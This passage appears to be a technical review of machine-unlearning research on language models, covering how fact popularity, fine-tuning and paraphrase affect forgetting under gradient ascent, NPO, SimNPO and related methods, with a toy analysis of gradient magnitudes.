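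Borisiuk and colleagues checked DUET's sitelink scores by having Llama-3.3-70B rate how prominent each fact was. They describe the two measures as strongly correlated, at 80.65% on one set of facts and 81.95% on questions about cities. But the caption of the plot they cite gives 81.95% as the overlap between two versions of the benchmark, in which 87 of 482 facts differed. That overlap doesn't measure how well sitelinks agree with Llama's ratings.

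A researcher can also skip outside measures and use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does this to confirm that its "Less Prominent Facts" are less prominent to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The method needs no training text, but it measures how well the model learned a fact, which depends on more than exposure. The paper also argues that universally known subjects such as Harry Potter are unrealistic targets for unlearning. This objection applies to much of the popular half of both benchmarks, since people are unlikely to ask a developer to remove facts like the capital of France.

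### What happened to the rest of the model's knowledge

UNLamb takes its questions and page-view counts from PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata. For their main comparison, Borisiuk and colleagues made one forget set from the 10% of facts with the fewest page views and another from the 10% with the most, about 1,160 facts each. The remaining 80% formed the retain set. They first trained each model on all 11,600 questions for five epochs, then unlearned one forget set for two epochs. Both steps used LoRA, which freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

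These are Llama-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L scores on the facts it was meant to forget, where lower is better, and on the retain set, where higher is better.

| Method | Rare facts: forget set | Rare facts: retain set | Popular facts: forget set | Popular facts: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| GA | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| GD | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
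| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Gradient ascent removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, but the model then scored only 41% on the retain set, compared with 87% after unlearning rare facts. Scores fell most on other facts about the same subjects, to 32% after unlearning popular facts and 84% after unlearning rare ones. In one example, a model that had unlearned the capital of France answered "LaBaguette". Gradient difference left the popular facts intact and did no damage. Only with RMU were popular facts harder to unlearn in both senses, since more of them survived and the retain score fell slightly more than it did for rare facts.

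It is more informative to compare runs that lose the same amount of retained knowledge, as Krishnan and colleagues did with general ability, than runs with the same settings, because a given learning rate (the size of each update) can be gentle for one group and drastic for the other. Borisiuk and colleagues make this comparison possible in an appendix, where they vary the retain loss weight $\lambda$ in gradient difference. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the model kept 94% on the retain set in both cases. It scored 68% on the popular facts and 77% on the rare ones, so the popular facts were slightly easier to remove at equal retention.

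NPO gives a similar result. Removing popular facts lowered the forget score by 0.59 and the retain score by 0.16, while removing rare facts lowered them by 0.21 and 0.05. The drop in forget score per point of retain score lost was therefore nearly the same. When the forget set grew to 15% of the facts, the researchers' recommended settings left a forget score of 0.499 and a retain score of 0.842 for popular facts, compared with 0.454 and 0.728 for rare facts. Here too, removing popular facts did less damage to retained knowledge, although the recommended method was gradient ascent for popular facts and gradient difference for rare ones.

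In the tables, scores on popular facts do change more with the settings than scores on rare facts. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the score on popular facts from 0.23 to 0.98, but on rare facts only from 0.71 to 0.82. A developer tuning the method on popular facts would have to get the setting right within a narrow range, and Borisiuk and colleagues reasonably suggest adapting the settings to popularity. They also claim that popular facts need more aggressive settings to be forgotten to the same degree. That doesn't fit their learning-rate tests with the 15% forget sets, where gradient ascent at the lowest rate halved the score on popular facts and left the score on rare facts at 0.941.

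In Gemma 7B, unlike in Llama, gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85, and gradient difference and NPO changed it even less. The retain score stayed at about 0.50 under all three methods. On rare facts, gradient ascent lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.25 and the retain score to 0.40. These results are the best evidence in UNLamb that popular facts survive unlearning. The researchers say the pattern mirrors that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but under the same method Llama lost most of its popular facts and much else. They offer differences in architecture or pretraining as likely reasons. Alternatively, the settings chosen on Llama may have been too weak for Gemma, and only a search over stronger settings could rule that out.

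### Does the effect grow with model size?

Borisiuk and colleagues report that the popularity effect is weak in small models and grows with model size. The clearest evidence is the damage from gradient ascent. The table below, calculated from their results, shows the share of its starting score that each Llama model kept after unlearning 10% of the facts.

| Model size | Rare facts left | Retain set left (rare removed) | Popular facts left | Retain set left (popular removed) |
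|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12% | 43% | 22% | 60% |
| 3B | 24% | 39% | 11% | 26% |
| 8B | 65% | 88% | 19% | 41% |

In the smallest model, removing rare facts did more damage than removing popular ones. At 3B, removing popular facts did more damage, and the gap widened to 47 percentage points at 8B. The trend is real by this measure, but the gap widened mostly because removing rare facts damaged the 8B model much less than the 3B model. The 8B model also forgot far fewer of the rare facts.

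The three models also differed in how well they knew the material at the start. After the same five epochs of training on the questions, the 1B model scored 0.129 on the retain set, the 3B model 0.341 and the 8B model 0.989. The smaller models had barely learned the facts that the test checks for forgetting, and the researchers themselves call 8B the smallest size at which the comparison means much. The trend therefore comes from comparing one model that knew the facts with two that mostly didn't. Krishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by training their small models until all of them knew the biographies.

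### Rare facts that the model had only just learned

Before fine-tuning, the original 8B model scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of UNLamb's facts and 0.051 on the rarest 15%, so it had learned about half of the popular facts and almost none of the rare ones in pretraining. Fine-tuning then raised both scores to nearly 1. The model therefore learned most of the rare facts only shortly before unlearning, and comparing rare with popular facts in this benchmark also compares new knowledge with old.

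After gradient ascent, the model still scored 0.633 on the rare facts, about twelve times its score before it was fine-tuned on them. The researchers conclude that rare facts can be removed cleanly, but in this run the model mostly hadn't forgotten them. On popular facts it ended at 0.191, well below the 0.536 it scored after pretraining, so unlearning did more than undo the fine-tuning.

The damage to the retain set is also hard to interpret. Its facts are of middling popularity, so the original model probably knew only some of them, and the researchers don't report how many. If the original score was between 0.05 and 0.54, a score of 0.409 after unlearning might not be much worse. Some of the apparent collateral damage would then be the loss of answers that fine-tuning had just added. The small drops on general benchmarks fit this reading. In the run that lost more than half of the retain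 score, MMLU fell only from 0.670 to 0.659 and HellaSwag from 0.788 to 0.749. But Krishnan and colleagues found that these two benchmarks can miss considerable damage, so the small drops don't rule it out.

All runs used a single random seed. Differences as large as 0.41 versus 0.87 probably aren't due to chance, but Borisiuk and colleagues don't estimate the variation for the smaller ones.

### A pretrained model against a fine-tuned one

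To limit DUET to facts that the model already knows, Borisiuk and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about 57,000 Wikidata facts and kept the 28,600 for which its answer was close in meaning to the correct one. They then compared the two common ways of testing unlearning, which *PreUnlearn* (2026) calls direct unlearning and fine-tuning-then-unlearning. The first starts from the released Llama-3.1-8B, and the second starts from the SFT model, which is the same Llama after LoRA training on all 28,600 questions. Most experiments used questions about cities, with 482 rare or popular facts to forget and 500 others to test retention.

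In the SFT models, the results at a learning rate of 0.00002 were as follows.

| Model and method | Rare facts: forget set | Rare facts: retain set | Popular facts: forget set | Popular facts: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before unlearning | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| Llama, GA | 0.350 | 0.931 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Llama, GD | 0.756 | 0.987 | 0.220 | 0.760 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.428 | 0.944 | 0.364 | 0.849 |
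| Gemma before unlearning | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.994 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, GA | 0.337 | 0.869 | 0.000 | 0.315 |
| Gemma, GD | 0.342 | 0.893 | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.298 | 0.873 | 0.961 | 0.931 |

For Llama, all three methods removed popular facts more fully than rare ones, but removing the popular facts did more damage to retained knowledge. For Gemma, gradient ascent destroyed the popular facts and most of the retain set, while gradient difference and NPO removed most of the rare facts but barely affected the popular ones. None of the three methods removed Gemma's popular facts without destroying most of the retain set, which is the strongest support in DUET for the claim that popularity makes unlearning harder.

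Another method, UNDIAL, gave the same result for Llama. It trains the model to match an adjusted version of its own output probabilities, in which the unwanted token is less likely. At the same learning rate, it lowered the SFT model's score on rare facts from 0.987 to 0.648, but on popular facts only from 0.935 to 0.865. The retain set scored 0.987 or above in both cases, so popular facts survived better without any difference in damage to the retain set.

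The greater damage to retained knowledge from removing popular facts may be partly specific to the city questions. On a mixed set of questions balanced across topics, the SFT model scored between 0.46 and 0.48 on popular facts after unlearning and between 0.65 and 0.67 on rare ones. Retain scores were almost identical, between 0.73 and 0.75. The researchers present this as confirming the asymmetry, but it shows that popular facts were easier to remove, with no extra damage to retained knowledge. They give no starting scores for this test, so the size of the drops is unknown.

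One possible explanation is that the most popular city facts share a few famous answers. Because a fact's score includes the answer's sitelinks, facts about many towns in France would rank high together. Hundreds of updates against the word "France" would lower accuracy on any retained question with the same answer. Borisiuk and colleagues don't report how often answers repeat, so this is a guess, but counting the answers in each forget set would be enough to check it.

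### Did the pretrained model relearn its popular facts?

In DUET's most surprising result, gradient ascent on popular facts raised the pretrained Llama's ROUGE-L score on those facts from 0.766 to 0.918. Gradient difference and NPO produced similar rises. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as additional training on familiar knowledge, and list unintended relearning among the dangers of unlearning directly from a pretrained model.

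They also had a second language model, DeepSeek, grade the answers for accuracy, and its scores moved the other way. Accuracy on the popular facts fell from 0.915 to 0.804 after gradient ascent, to 0.817 after gradient difference and to 0.793 after NPO. DeepSeek also rated the answers less fluent. If the model had relearned the facts, its answers should have become more accurate.

A change in the style of the answers could explain both movements. Before unlearning, the judge accepted many answers that scored poorly on ROUGE-L, so the model was probably giving correct answers in different words from the reference. Unlearning might then have pushed it towards answers that contain more of the reference's words but are more often wrong, for instance because they name several places. Reading a sample of the answers could test this, but the paper includes none from these runs. The probabilities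 don't support relearning either. After gradient ascent, the average rank of the correct token among all possible next tokens worsened from 34 to 42, where 1 is the model's top choice.

The judge's scores and the token ranks also have problems. The SFT model reproduced the rare answers almost word for word, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.987, but the judge rated its accuracy at only 0.773. The correct token had an average rank of 111 in that model, which is implausible when its answers are nearly perfect. Borisiuk and colleagues wrote in a February preprint that ROUGE "reliably reflects semantic correctness" here, and in the published version that the judge's accuracy closely tracks ROUGE-L. But for the pretrained Llama on popular facts, the two scores moved in opposite directions under all three methods. They also did so for the pretrained Gemma on rare facts, where gradient ascent halved the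 ROUGE-L score and raised the judge's from 0.212 to 0.369.

The paper's opening diagram, which summarizes how each combination of model and fact type responds to unlearning, conflicts with the main Llama results for popular facts in both pretrained and SFT models. For the pretrained model, it lists "very strong erasure even at moderate LR", with retention collapsing earliest. But at a learning rate in the middle of the range tested, ROUGE-L on these facts rose, accuracy as scored by the judge fell by about a tenth, and retention barely changed. For the SFT model, the diagram shows popular facts being forgotten more slowly than rare ones, but all three methods erased them more fully. The diagram may describe other learning rates, or the pretrained Gemma, in which gradient ascent did erase popular facts and severely reduce retention.

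### Is it easier to unlearn after fine-tuning?

Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them, and report that this gives 10–50% higher retention. At the learning rate used in their main results, this holds for rare facts, where the fine-tuned (SFT) model scored 0.931 on the retain set after gradient ascent and the pretrained model scored 0.717. For popular facts the order reversed, with 0.733 for the SFT model and 0.864 for the pretrained one. The SFT model's training had also included the retain questions, and it scored 0.990 before unlearning, against 0.871 for the pretrained model. Fine-tuning did clearly improve forgetting. By the judge's measure, the pretrained model kept most of its popular facts, while the SFT model lost most of them.

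Other work also finds that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compares four unlearning methods with five editing methods, which change a model's answer to a specific question. Basic unlearning appeared to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, while editing appeared to work better on knowledge from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* suggests this is because many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse.

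In DUET, though, unlearning did more than reverse the fine-tuning. The SFT model ended at 0.206 on popular facts, far below the pretrained model's 0.766 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have put the answers in a form that the unlearning updates could reach. The method of fine-tuning also seems to matter. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters instead of using LoRA, NPO at the same learning rate left the score on popular facts at 0.997, compared with 0.364 for the LoRA version. At twice that learning rate, gradient difference reduced the score on popular facts to 0.044 but left rare facts at 0.942, so the popular facts were again forgotten first.

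Fine-tuning first has a drawback in practice, because a developer who wanted a model to forget how to make a pathogen more dangerous would begin by training it on exactly that. The benefit might also be smaller than it looks, because both benchmarks test the model on the same questions used for unlearning. Testing this way hid the effect of repetition in Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies. DUET's SFT model might likewise have lost the answer to one wording of a question while keeping the fact, and neither benchmark includes reworded questions that would reveal this.

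## Why do unlearning updates move a confidently held fact so slowly?

Krishnan and colleagues attribute the effect of repetition to the model's stronger "belief" in frequent facts. This belief can be understood as the probability the model already gives the answer, which affects the size of each unlearning update. When the model is nearly certain of an answer, the first gradient ascent updates are close to zero.

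### The force on a near-certain answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct token and $p$ its probability, then

$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p.$$

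Ordinary training raises $\log p$ and gradient ascent lowers it, so in both cases the gradient on the answer's logit has size $1-p$. This is 0.1 for an answer at $p = 0.9$ and 0.001 for one at $p = 0.999$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the gradient is also badly scaled when the answer's probability is close to zero. There it stays close to its maximum of 1, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on facts that the model no longer gives.

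The simplest way to see the consequences is a toy model with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the margin, which is the difference between the two logits. A gradient-ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the right answer's logit by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises the other's by the same amount, so the margin falls by $2\eta(1-p)$. Since $1-p = 1/(1+e^m)$, treating the steps as continuous and integrating from the starting margin down to zero, where $p = 0.5$, gives

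$$\text{steps} \approx \frac{m + e^m - 1}{2\eta}.$$

The table uses $\eta = 0.1$. The last column is calculated as if every step lowered the margin by 0.2, the most a plain step could achieve.

| Starting probability | Starting margin | Steps to $p = 0.5$, plain gradient | Steps to $p = 0.5$, equal margin steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 51 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 510 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 5,000 | 35 |

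With plain gradients, the fact held at probability 0.999 takes about a hundred times as long to unlearn as the fact at 0.9. Its probability barely changes for most of that time, and after 2,500 steps it has fallen only to 0.998. A test of whether the model still gives the right answer would show no progress until close to the end.

The same equation also describes learning. If the model starts at $p = 0.5$ and trains on a fact $n$ times, gradient ascent needs another $n$ steps to return it to $p = 0.5$, so in this toy model the difficulty of unlearning is proportional to the exposure count. If each unlearning step instead lowered the margin by the same amount, the difficulty would grow only with the logarithm of the count, because ten times as many repetitions add about 2.3 to the margin of a well-learned fact. Real pretraining is much messier, since a model partly forgets a fact between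 appearances. The toy model shows how repetition could slow unlearning, but it isn't evidence that it does.

### What the optimiser does with a small gradient

Few unlearning runs use plain gradients. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore barely changes the updates, and Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they vary the weights of their losses. If every fact in a forget set has a probability of 0.999, the gradients are about a hundred times smaller than they would be at 0.9, but Adam scales them back up. The margin then falls in roughly equal steps, so facts at 0.999 take about three times as long to unlearn as facts at 0.9.

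For gradient ascent alone on facts the model holds with similar confidence, the ratio of three is probably closer to practice than the ratio of a hundred. The studies of common and rare facts mostly unlearned one group at a time, so a tiny starting gradient is unlikely to explain a large gap between the two groups' runs by itself.

A retain loss could be one reason that updates move a confidently held fact so slowly. Adam rescales the sum of the forget and retain gradients but doesn't change the proportions between them. If the model gives retained facts a probability of 0.9, each contributes a logit gradient of 0.1, against 0.001 from a forget-set fact at 0.999, so the retained facts largely determine the update. This would explain why, in the UNLamb benchmark, gradient ascent alone removed most of Llama's popular facts but gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, left them intact.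 The retain loss could also have protected those facts in other ways, for instance by training the model on questions with the same answers.

Facts also share weights. An update to unlearn one capital city changes parameters that the model uses for other capitals, so unlearning weaker facts can weaken a strongly held one even if that fact contributes no gradient itself. The toy model doesn't include shared weights, and its step counts don't predict how many steps a real run needs.

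### What NPO and SimNPO change

NPO and SimNPO both multiply the gradient-ascent update by a weight. With $r$ as before for the share of its original probability that the answer still has, the NPO loss equals $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Every weight starts at 1, so a one-token answer at 0.999 still starts with a force of 0.001.

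SimNPO has no reference model. Its loss equals $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + \bar\pi^{\beta})$, where $\bar\pi = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar\pi^{\beta}}{1+\bar\pi^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

We can use the toy model, with $\beta = 1$ and plain gradients, to see how these weights affect two facts that start at 0.9 and 0.999.

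| Loss | Steps for the weak fact to reach 0.5 | Steps for the strong fact to reach 0.5 | Weak fact's margin by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 51 | 5,020 | −994 |
| NPO | 55 | 5,040 | −7.7 |
| SimNPO | 59 | 5,040 | −7.6 |

Neither NPO nor SimNPO moves the strong fact any sooner than gradient ascent does. Their advantage is that they almost stop pushing on the weak fact once it is gone, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering its margin by about 0.2 at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Under gradient ascent, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. If the same holds in real models, SimNPO should show the same frequency gap as gradient ascent, and it did in most of Krishnan and colleagues' experiments.

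### The argument against NPO's reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimNPO, argues that NPO distributes unlearning effort poorly between facts that are easy and hard to unlearn. Suppose two one-token answers both now have a probability of 0.3, but one started at 0.999 and the other at 0.35. With $\beta = 1$, NPO gives the first a gradient weight of 0.46 and the second 0.92, because the first has already fallen much further. NPO therefore gives twice the weight to the fact the model knew less well at the start. SimNPO gives both a weight of 0.46.

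Fan and colleagues make the stronger claim that strong memorisation makes NPO's weight smaller. That is true only after the probabilities have started to fall, since all the weights equal 1 at the first step, as they point out in a second criticism. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, most of NPO's weights stayed near 1 during the first epoch, and the model lost more of its general ability early on than it did with SimNPO. The bias also depends on $\beta$. Fan and colleagues searched values between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the two weights in the example would be 0.94 and 0.99, so the bias nearly disappears for short answers.

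In their most direct test, Zhang and colleagues split a TOFU forget set in half, trained Llama-2-7B on one half and the retain set, and then unlearned both halves together. Each half's score below is its forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

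| Score | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Half never trained on | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| General ability | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

NPO failed on the memorised half and SimNPO didn't, which fits the argument. But the experiment compares facts the model had memorised with facts it was never trained on, a much cruder contrast than common against rare. The 0.01 is also odd, because neither the original model nor the retrained one was trained on the unmemorised half, so the test should have found little difference between them. A smaller experiment, with a GPT-2 model trained on artificial sequences of ten symbols, gave a similar result but has the same limitation, because its "weakly memorised" sequences were also left out of pretraining.

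Answer length also matters. With NPO, forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of TOFU answers and 0.81 on the longer half. Fan and colleagues explain this with a rough calculation in which NPO needs fewer steps as answers get longer, while SimNPO needs about the same number at any length. Answers such as "Beijing" would then be among the hardest for NPO, however often they appeared in pretraining.

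Dropping the reference model may reduce general ability, but the evidence is mixed. In their TOFU tests, Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO preserved general ability slightly better than NPO when the model forgot 5% of the authors (0.58 against 0.57) and clearly better at 10% (0.62 against 0.55). By contrast, *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their general ability, even with a retain loss, because nothing in the forget loss ties them to the original model.

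### One learning rate for a mixed forget set

A developer normally chooses one learning rate and one stopping point for the whole forget set. In the toy model, if training stops when the weak fact, which started at 0.9, reaches 0.5, the strong fact, which started at 0.999, still has a probability that rounds to 0.999. Continuing until the strong fact falls means thousands more steps of nearly full-strength updates to the weak fact, which the model has already lost. A higher learning rate speeds up the decline of both facts by the same factor. Adam doesn't help within a single batch either, because it rescales the combined gradient, in which the weak fact's contribution is still a hundred times as large.

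In a real network, the extra push on weakly held facts damages the weights they share with everything else. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then declined drastically, along with general ability. In Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's experiment on real text, some passages were still strongly memorised when others had fallen far below the target. This is the best direct evidence that unlearning progresses unevenly, though the experiment used memorised passages rather than facts of known frequency.

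Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute the damage to excessively large updates. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the multiplier grows as a token's probability falls. To counter this, they weight each token by $p^\alpha$. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, with 5% of TOFU's authors to forget, and measured how much of the forget and retain sets could still be extracted. Every run included an extra loss to protect other knowledge.

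| Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.774 | 0.828 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| NPO | 0.076 | 0.175 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.005 | 0.471 |

Weighting helped a great deal, which supports the view that much of the harm comes from continuing to push on facts the model has already lost. But it does little for near-certain answers. The force becomes $p^\alpha(1-p)$. At the setting used, $\alpha = 5$, it is greatest at about $p = 0.83$ and only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$.

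Wang and colleagues also checked which examples NPO weights most heavily. It generally gave larger weights to examples whose removal did little harm to other knowledge. But it gave small weights to some examples that could have been unlearned effectively with little such harm, and moderate weights to some whose removal did considerable harm.

The same tension exists within a single answer. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that the words annotators marked as important tend to have lower likelihood. Weighting low-likelihood tokens more heavily removed knowledge more completely, while weighting them less preserved more of the model's other knowledge.

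### Where measurements fit the account and where they don't

Wang and colleagues' measurements during a run are consistent with a slow start. They multiplied the gradient of the unlearning loss by the gradient of the model's loss on the forget set, which estimates how much a small step will change the model's knowledge. For gradient ascent on TOFU, the effect began near zero, became extreme between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, and then shrank. Fan and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.99 for TOFU answers before unlearning, so the formula predicts a weak initial effect. However, the learning rate also rose gradually during the first epoch, which would have delayed the collapse anyway.

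Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies fit the simple account less well. Accuracy on the questions used for unlearning fell at a similar rate for the repeated and unrepeated people, with no sign of a slower start for the repeated ones. The groups differed only when the model completed biographies, which the updates did not target directly. Larger starting margins for the repeated people could still explain this difference without a vanishing gradient. If unlearning the questions lowered the margins of both groups' biographies by similar amounts, more of the repeated people's margins would stay above zero, keeping their accuracy higher. UNLamb contradicts the simple account more plainly, because gradient ascent at the same settings removed more of Llama's popular facts than of its rare ones.

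In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the correct token and its strongest competitor at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. They compared 14 methods on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of the 42 combinations, this margin stopped falling while it was still above that of a model that had never trained on the forget set. They argue that the force from losses such as NPO fades as the answer's probability falls, until the retain loss balances it. By their analysis, training for longer would not help. So a loss like NPO has little force on a fact both when the model is nearly certain of it and when the model has almost stopped giving it. Yin and colleagues averaged over the forget set and did not compare strongly and weakly held facts, so their results are about where unlearning stops and don't show whether confident facts start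 more slowly.

The toy model's other large simplification is that it has only one wrong answer. In a real model, much of the probability taken from "Beijing" may go to "Peking" or to a longer sentence that contains the same fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that gradient ascent and NPO both first raised the probability of other likely responses, including paraphrases of the answer. Gradient ascent later wiped out the probability of those responses too, while under NPO they stayed likely. *ReLearn* (2025) found that the outcome depends on the model. Llama 2 often had several likely candidates, so pushing down the first could promote a second that was also sensitive. Gemma tended to put nearly all its probability on one token, and pushing that token down spread the probability over random ones. An answer's margin over its nearest competitor can therefore disappear while the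 model still states the same fact in other words.

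## Is a fact harder to remove when it was stated in many ways or stored in many places?

Krishnan and colleagues' biography experiment left open whether repetition or variety of wording made the repeated facts harder to unlearn. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri varied the wording in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned models on invented facts, each stated in one wording or in three, and then tried to make the models unlearn some of them.

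An unlearning method might have to suppress every wording the model has learned, so a fact stated in three wordings would be harder to remove. But varied wording might also lead the model to store the fact in a more orderly way, which would make it easier to remove.

### One wording or three

The first dataset, Eval-DU+, contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. One sentence says that Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father, and a paraphrase says that the father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry. The second dataset, TOFU+, rewords the questions and answers of the TOFU benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B on both datasets and Gemma2-2B on Eval-DU+, updating all parameters. For Eval-DU+, they used the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

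They trained each model on four versions of the data. In one, every fact had a single wording. In the others, the forget set, the retain set or both had three wordings per fact. The forget set contained 100 of the 862 facts in Eval-DU+, chosen at random, and 40 questions in TOFU+.

The researchers unlearned with gradient ascent and with task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction:

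$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta).$$

A larger $\alpha$ removes more. The unlearning text stated each fact in one or three wordings that the model hadn't seen, and the tests used other new wordings. A fact's score in Eval-DU+ was the probability the model gave to the word or name that completes the sentence.

Models trained on more wordings begin with higher scores, so the researchers compared how fast the scores fell. Let $u$ be the forget-set score divided by its value before unlearning, and $v$ the same ratio for the retain set. Stronger unlearning traces a curve from $u = v = 1$ towards zero, and their main measure is the area under it:

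$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 v \, du.$$

A Norm-AUC of 0.5 means that the two scores fall at the same rate, so unlearning isn't selective. A value of 1 would mean that the model lost the whole forget set before losing any retained knowledge. If the curve has the form $v = u^k$, a model that has lost half its score on the forget set keeps about 68% of its retain score at a Norm-AUC of 0.64 and 63% at 0.60.

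The table shows averages, calculated from the published results, over the two methods and the two kinds of unlearning text.

| Model and dataset | One wording for all facts | Three wordings, forget set only | Three wordings, retain set only | Three wordings for all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
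| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing only the forget set made unlearning less selective in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Paraphrasing only the retain set made it more selective in 19, with one tie, and paraphrasing everything helped in 18, with two ties. The direction is consistent, but the differences are small, and the tables include no estimate of variation between runs. The TOFU+ results are also hard to interpret because, after fine-tuning on one wording, Llama2-7B gave its training answers an average probability of 0.99 but reworded ones only 0.12, so its test score could not fall much during unlearning.

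### How the published version changed the headline

The June 2025 preprint of *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* concluded more simply that paraphrasing during training improves unlearning. It compared only models trained on one wording of every fact with models trained on several wordings of every fact. The models trained on several wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, and the preprint recommended adding paraphrases to fine-tuning data. At least three of the four exceptions came from Llama3-8B, which the published version no longer includes.

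The two mixed conditions in the published version show that this gain combines two opposite effects, since paraphrasing the retained facts helps and paraphrasing the facts to be removed hurts. A developer who expects deletion requests but doesn't know which facts they will cover can still paraphrase everything, but someone who publishes many descriptions of one person may make that person's details harder to remove.

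Even the combined gain depends on the measure. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B scored 0.47 on new wordings of Eval-DU+ facts if it had trained on one wording, and 0.68 if it had trained on three. Wu and colleagues also measured how much retained knowledge was left once unlearning had lowered the forget-set score to 0.1. With gradient ascent on one new wording, the retain score was then about the same for both models, at 0.16 for the one trained on one wording and 0.15 for the one trained on three.

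With gradient difference, paraphrasing everything raised Norm-AUC on Eval-DU+ by at most 0.003, while paraphrasing only the forget set lowered it by 0.034 to 0.054. The evidence that extra wordings of the target do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that paraphrasing everything helps.

### Variety or repetition?

This design doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition. The number of epochs was the same whether a fact had one wording or three, so the models saw a paraphrased fact three times as often (15 times instead of 5 for Llama2-7B, and 24 instead of 8 for Gemma2-2B). Wu and colleagues describe the comparison as covering the effect of frequency. They didn't run a control that showed one wording three times per epoch, which would have held the exposure count fixed.

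Repetition alone could produce the pattern in the table. The forget set received three times as many exposures per fact as the retain set in one condition, the same number in two, and a third as many in the last. Unlearning was least selective in the first condition and usually most selective in the last. This suggests that selective removal depends on how strongly the model has learned a fact compared with the facts it must keep. The same imbalance, already noted in Krishnan and colleagues' OLMo experiments, may account for some of the gap they found.

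Varied wording probably contributed something. Models trained on one wording or three fitted their training text about equally well, but those trained on three did much better on unseen wordings. Controlled experiments reviewed in *Facts in Stats* found that extra copies of one sentence usually don't have this effect. Whether knowledge that generalises across wordings is also harder to unlearn at the same exposure count remains untested here.

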